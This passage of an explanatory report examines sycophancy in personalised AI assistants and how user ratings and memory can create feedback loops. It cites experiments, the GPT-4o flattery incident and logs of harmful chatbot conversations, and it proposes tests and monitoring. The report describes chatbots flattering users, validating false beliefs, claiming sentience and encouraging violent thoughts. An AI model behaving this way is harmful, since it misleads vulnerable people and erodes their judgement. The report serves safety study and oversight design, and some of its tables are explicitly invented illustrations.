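A reasonable rule would be to withhold the profile when users ask the model to judge their own claims, plans or conduct, and when the subject is medical, financial or politically contested. The model could still use the profile for requests such as recipes or travel ideas. The system should decide whether to use the profile by looking only at the question, because a profile that sways the answer could sway this decision too. The rule also has to cover retrieved conversations, since they can make the model agree with the user more even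 without a profile.

Such a rule will miss some questions. If it caught 80% of those that matter, and the ones it missed were typical, GPT-4o Mini's rise would shrink from 21.4 points to about 4. The missed questions might well be worse, though. For example, "just soup again today!" doesn't look like a medical question, but the dieter's profile would make the model more likely to congratulate them.

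Withholding everything would also remove facts that make answers safer. The company can keep those facts by applying the earlier rule that a profile may only make an answer more cautious. When the dieter asks about skipping dinner, the model drafts its answer without knowing that the dieter likes encouragement, and a separate check then uses the 400 calories to add a warning.

### A paired test

Before release, the company can run a small version of the SycoDrift comparison on its own system. Suppose it collects 400 messages that each contain a false claim, and pairs each with a different consenting user's profile. The model answers every message with and without the profile, and nothing else changes. A grader who doesn't know which answers used the profile marks the cases of inappropriate agreement. The following results are invented.

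| | Agrees inappropriately with profile | Answers properly with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees inappropriately without profile | 64 | 16 |
| Answers properly without profile | 40 | 280 |

With the profile, inappropriate agreement rose from 80 of 400 answers (20%) to 104 (26%). The grade was the same with and without the profile in 344 pairs. In the other 56, the answer was worse with the profile 40 times and worse without it 16 times. If the profile had no effect, each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about twice in a thousand tests.

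The company should also generate the no-profile answers twice, to learn how often the grade changes by chance. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu's comparison lacked this check. Adding another user's profile would show whether the profile's content matters, and reversing one stated belief would show whether the model follows that belief. The test should include new conversations, where the profile comes directly before the question. In the SycoDrift experiment, the profile had its largest effect there.

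Some of the messages should contain true claims, because a model that contradicts everyone would otherwise pass. Users should also compare the two versions on ordinary requests without knowing which is which. If they don't prefer the personalised one, the company has little reason to put the profile in the prompt.

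## Watching for feedback loops after release

Tests before release measure an assistant at one moment. Once people start using it, its answers may change what they want. Their ratings then reflect those changes, and the company trains the next model on them. A dieter who reads praise for the diet every day may start choosing answers that praise it more often, so the next model learns a stronger preference than the dieter had at the start. Kim and colleagues' models drifted over repeated training rounds without any users, but after release users' preferences can change too.

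A hypothetical calculation shows how the two movements combine. At first, the dieter chooses praise in 60% of comparisons. Each month the company starts with a model that praises and warns equally often and trains it on the dieter's latest choices. The dieter's rate of choosing praise then moves a tenth of the way towards the model's rate of giving it.

| | Dieter's choices at the start | Model's answers at the start | Dieter's choices after a year | Model's answers after a year |
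|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta 0.5, dieter moves | 60% | 69% | 75% | 90% |
| Beta 0.5, dieter doesn't move | 60% | 69% | 60% | 69% |
| Beta 1, dieter moves | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A runaway loop occurs only when the model amplifies a user's preferences and those preferences can change. The result in the last row may be too optimistic, because the calculation leaves out the possibility that repetition alone entrenches preferences.

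A monthly check for balance wouldn't reveal the problem. If half of a company's users start by choosing an encouraging tone 60% of the time and the other half do so 40% of the time, then under the conditions in the first row those rates become 75% and 25% in a year, while the average stays at 50%.

### Telling a changed model from a changed user

Suppose the company's records show that the assistant praised the diet in 70% of its answers in January and 85% in June. Several things could have caused the increase, and each needs a different check.

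| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The model drifted | Put the same questions, with the same profile, to the January and June models |
| The stored profile changed | Give the same model the January profile and then the June one |
| The dieter asks different questions | Put the June questions to the January model |
| The dieter's views changed | Ask the dieter the same survey questions in both months, and compare any change with a control group's |

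The average across all users can also rise because cautious people leave and enthusiasts join, so the company should calculate it separately for people who were present in both months.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that feedback between people and language models can lock a whole population into a false belief. In their mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity, such as how many calories an adult needs. Each person keeps making noisy observations, and the system combines everyone's current estimates and broadcasts the result. Each person treats the broadcast as independent evidence, although it is partly based on their own earlier estimate. People therefore count their old observations twice, and the system includes the double counting in its next broadcast.

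The outcome depends on trust. The system gives each person's estimate a weight λ₁, and each person gives the system's estimate a weight λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. With n people, a full trip round the loop multiplies the influence of old opinions by

n × λ₁ × λ₂

If this is 1 or less, new observations eventually outweigh old opinions and everyone's estimate approaches the true value. If it is more than 1, old opinions gain influence faster than observations accumulate, and the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

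The proof is sound for people who reason in this way, but it describes them becoming certain too early, not becoming more extreme. The value the group settles on is a weighted average of what its members observed, so it can't lie outside the range of their observations. The proof also assumes that there is a true answer, so it can apply to the belief that 400 calories a day is enough, but not to a taste for short replies.

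Qiu and colleagues say that personalising a model "merely shrinks" the echo chamber, from one for all users to a small one for each user. Their formula supports this only if λ₁ × λ₂ exceeds 1, because n is 1 when there is a single user. Weights of 0.1 give just 0.01. To exceed 1, at least one side has to give the other more weight than it gives itself. A personalised system may well give its user that much weight, because it is built to fit that user. A pooled system has to divide its weight among many people, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each member tends to fall as a group grows. Whether the small chamber is harder or easier to escape than the large one depends on these weights, which nobody has measured.

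They also ran simulations in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, the simulated people converged near one end of the range of opinion, which the mathematics doesn't predict. But the simulated people were instructed to consult the authority and update their views, and they received no new evidence that could contradict it. The result shows that language models can act out such a loop, but it is little evidence of how often people would.

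The third part of the paper uses WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models on another website over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the diversity of ideas in people's messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. For the heaviest 1% of users, the estimated effect of these switches was negative on all six measures of diversity, but statistically significant on only two.

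Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and want randomised trials to follow. The data are compatible with the hypothesis, but users might write about fewer subjects because a new version is better at certain tasks and they use it more for those. Someone who writes about fewer subjects also hasn't necessarily become surer about any of them, and the data don't measure what any user believed.

### What an agreeable assistant does to people

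Experiments can directly measure how a model's agreeableness affects people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 2,405 people. Even one exchange with an agreeable model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint describes two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which most outside judges had blamed the narrator. They then read an AI response that either supported the narrator or agreed with the judges, and answered questions as if they were the narrator. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants in both were randomly assigned to get either the agreeable version of the AI or the other version. The table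 shows the difference the agreeable version made, in points on a seven-point scale.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People also rated the agreeable responses about 9% higher for quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. So the exchange that hardened their view of the conflict also produced the kind of rating that would train the next model to agree more. This is the best evidence so far that the two halves of the loop can occur together.

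Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, the difference between the groups must come from the responses. But both groups in the preprint received AI advice, so the comparison can't show whether the agreeable version made people surer or the critical one made them doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues asked what people intended to do and didn't observe whether they apologised. They also took their measurements straight after the exchange, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts, and it would matter much more if it grew over a year of use than if it faded by the next day.

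The common precaution of excluding identity from personalisation would not have stopped the assistant from taking the user's side in these conflicts, because they were ordinary disputes between people.

*A chatbot that gave way*

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) tested personalisation itself and found little change in people. They recruited 266 Americans and gave each a disputed topic, such as whether schools should require community service. A control group read a fixed statement opposing their view. The others spent at least ten minutes debating GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against them. For half of the debaters, the chatbot also received their background, general opinions and initial position on the topic.

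| Average change on a five-point scale | Person | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed statement | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

Neither chatbot changed people significantly more than the fixed statement did. The chatbots themselves shifted a good deal, mostly towards the person they were supposed to oppose. Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that personalisation amplified the shifts in both people and chatbots is too strong. The difference between the two chatbot groups was 0.06 points for people, which is negligible given how much individuals varied. For the chatbots it was 0.29 points, about 1.7 times the standard error I calculated from the reported averages and spreads, so even this may be chance.

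The averages also treat a one-point move towards the chatbot the same as a one-point move away, so they could hide some people becoming more entrenched and others less. And a chatbot that starts by opposing the user is a poor test of what happens when a chatbot agrees from the beginning, as the dieter's would.

People in this experiment noticed that the chatbot had moved closer to them but underestimated by how much, so a company can't rely on users to report that their assistant has begun to echo them. The shift ended with the conversation, but a memory or a training run could carry it into the next one.

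### Ratings and harm in real conversations

Experiments last minutes, and researchers cannot ethically encourage a participant's dangerous belief for months. Records of ordinary use cover longer periods and more serious subjects, but they provide weaker evidence about cause.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They used language models to classify the conversations so that researchers didn't have to read private text. They looked for signs that an exchange could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort beliefs. The most common route was validation of what the user already thought, and the problem grew as the conversation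 went on in most of the moderate or severe cases.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations, users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms got a thumbs-up more often than conversations overall. Among conversations with signs that harm had actually happened, the thumbs-up rate was also above the overall rate when users had adopted a false belief, but it was well below that rate when they had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, which they often said they regretted.

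A company can therefore use ratings to find advice that users regret, but not false beliefs that they still hold. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to give a low rating to the assistant that confirmed it. Ratings may also miss advice that users regret, since a person who acts on bad advice may never return to the conversation.

This doesn't establish that distortion causes approval. People who choose to rate conversations may be unusual, and each rating covers a whole conversation, which may have pleased the user for other reasons. Biased ratings also don't necessarily bias the next model. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's preference models to select responses to 360 prompts written to invite these harms, harmful responses didn't become much more or less common. The preference model had also learned to favour honest and harmless responses, which may have offset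 the effect of user approval without reversing it.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined much more serious cases. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically, many of them members of a support group. A language model labelled each message using 28 categories the researchers had developed from the logs. Over 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21.2% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

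The 80% figure has no baseline. Moore and colleagues included only people who reported harm and whose logs showed signs of delusion, with no comparison group of similar people who used chatbots heavily without trouble. If sycophancy is nearly as common in harmless conversations, it can't by itself explain these cases. The order of events is also hard to interpret. Declarations of romantic interest tended to precede much longer conversations, but the declarations might prolong a conversation or might come from people who were already absorbed in it.

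The logs are most useful for showing a company what to look for. Several warning signs, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious, would never appear in a list of users' preferences. Psychiatric researchers quoted in the Hindustan Times' *The three chatbot behaviors that can drive humans to delusional thinking* (2026) suggest that agreement, imitation of the user's language and heavy personalisation reinforce one another. This explanation of such cases is plausible, but it still needs to be tested in an experiment that varies the three separately.

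### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, is an example of ratings pushing a model towards agreement. The release began on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also included more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A safety score added to a user's reward can be weakened in the same way. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

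The tests before release missed the problem for different reasons. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version in a randomised comparison and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. If people prefer agreement, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a test of user preference like this comparison will favour the more sycophantic model.

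On Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. In a shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily and give users more control through personalisation. A setting the user chooses openly is safer than a preference inferred from ratings, although a user can still ask for constant praise.

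The incident is evidence that users' ratings can affect how a model behaves, though OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It doesn't show that users' preferences changed in those few days. The ratings shaped one model for everyone, so this wasn't a failure of personalised training.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported reductions in sycophancy. The Hindustan Times article reports that OpenAI has discontinued GPT-4o and that, by OpenAI's figures, sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% with GPT-5. Anthropic found sycophancy most often in conversations about relationships, retrained its models in response, and says that Opus 4.7 had half the rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship advice. These companies' own measurements suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy once they test for it, but they don't measure the effects on users.

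### Longer experience with recommendations

Websites personalised recommendations of videos, music and news long before chatbots personalised answers. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes the same loop in recommendation systems. People's preferences affect what they click on, but their behaviour also creates preferences, so a system that steers clicks can end up changing tastes. The paper proposes a framework but doesn't test it.

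The evidence on whether recommender systems create echo chambers is mixed. Qiu and colleagues cite randomised trials, observational studies and simulations that found they do, and other studies that found the opposite. They cite a 2024 study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues on both sides, and note that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion. Years of research on systems with very large numbers of users have not settled the question, so a confident prediction about personalised chatbots would be premature.

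Chatbots also differ from video sites in ways that could make the loop stronger or weaker. A video site can recommend only what someone has made, so a person with an unusual obsession may run out of material, while a chatbot can write new praise for a 400-calorie diet every day and answer the user's doubts one by one. But a chatbot can also correct a mistake patiently and in private, which a list of videos can't do. The loop could also be weaker because many chatbots still learn mainly from their users as a group, whereas recommendations have long been individual.

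Franklin and colleagues distinguish changing a preference from manipulating one. People have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may want to enjoy exercise more or lose a prejudice, and would welcome an assistant that helped. Monitoring that treats every change as damage would wrongly flag these cases, so it has to include asking people whether they endorse the change and know how it came about.

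### A monitoring design

A company can study the loop in its own product by randomly assigning consenting new users to three groups. The first gets an assistant without personalisation, the second gets one that learns from each user for a month and then stops, and the third gets one that keeps learning. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of initial personalisation, and comparing the last two shows the effect of continued learning, including any loop.

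The three groups must share a base model that stays fixed during the study. If the company retrained it on everyone's ratings, all the groups might drift together, and comparing them would not reveal the drift. For the same reason, the design would not have caught the GPT-4o update, which changed the model for everybody. To detect such changes, the company has to run the same tests on every new base model and compare the results with those from a saved older version.

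#### Fixed questions for the assistant and the user

Each month, the company asks a copy of each user's assistant the same 100 questions, using that user's current profile. It uses a copy so that the questions don't enter the assistant's memory of the user or the user's training data. The questions include false claims about health, money and personal conflicts, and true claims that the assistant should accept. A grader marks each answer without knowing which group or month it came from.

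The company should ask users fixed questions too, because a change in the assistant doesn't show that users' preferences have become entrenched. At the start and after three and six months, it should ask them how far they agree with a set of statements, such as "An adult can stay healthy on 400 calories a day", and how sure they are. It should also survey people who have stopped using the assistant, because those who regret its advice may be the first to leave. Asking users to rate a few old answers again after a month would show whether they still approve of them.

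#### The average and the tail

Invented results for 10,000 users in each group show why the average isn't enough. Each percentage is the share of false claims that a user's assistant endorsed.

| | Average, all users | Average, users below 50% | Users at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups at the start | 20.4% | 20.0% | 100 |
| No personalisation, month 6 | 20.4% | 20.0% | 105 |
| Learning stopped, month 6 | 20.4% | 19.7% | 160 |
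| Learning continued, month 6 | 20.4% | 18.9% | 300 |

The overall average is the same in every row, so a company that watched only the first column would conclude that nothing had changed. But in the group whose assistants kept learning, the number of people whose assistants endorsed at least half of the false claims rose from 100 at the start to 300, and the average share of claims those assistants endorsed rose from 60% to 70%. The overall average stayed the same because most people's assistants in that group became slightly more willing to correct them, perhaps because those people liked being corrected.

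The company should count everyone above a fixed threshold each month, as well as following the people who were most extreme at the start. Following only those people would miss the dieter who was unremarkable in January. It can also give false reassurance, because some of January's highest scores will be high by luck and will fall at the next test whatever the company does. The company therefore has to compare these people with equally extreme users in the control group. It should analyse the survey answers in the same way, because an average can hide a few people who have become much surer of something dangerous.

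Counting rare cases takes many users. With 200 people in each group, the same rates would give six extreme users with continued learning and two without personalisation, a difference that chance could easily produce. A company with a smaller budget could give everyone a short survey and fully test the assistants of a random sample.

Before starting the study, the company should decide what result would stop it, allowing for the higher chance of a false alarm when results are checked every month. If the number of extreme users rises past that point, the company can halt learning for all users on the preference dimension responsible. It still needs to offer help to anyone whose answers suggest immediate danger, whichever group they belong to.

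Even a large study will usually miss the rarest harms. If personalisation led one user in 100,000 into a delusion like those in Moore and colleagues' logs, a study of 10,000 users would have about a 90% chance of including no such case. A company with a hundred million users would still have about a thousand cases. The company would have to find them through complaints, reports from relatives and contact with clinicians, and someone with the authority to stop the learning would have to read those reports.
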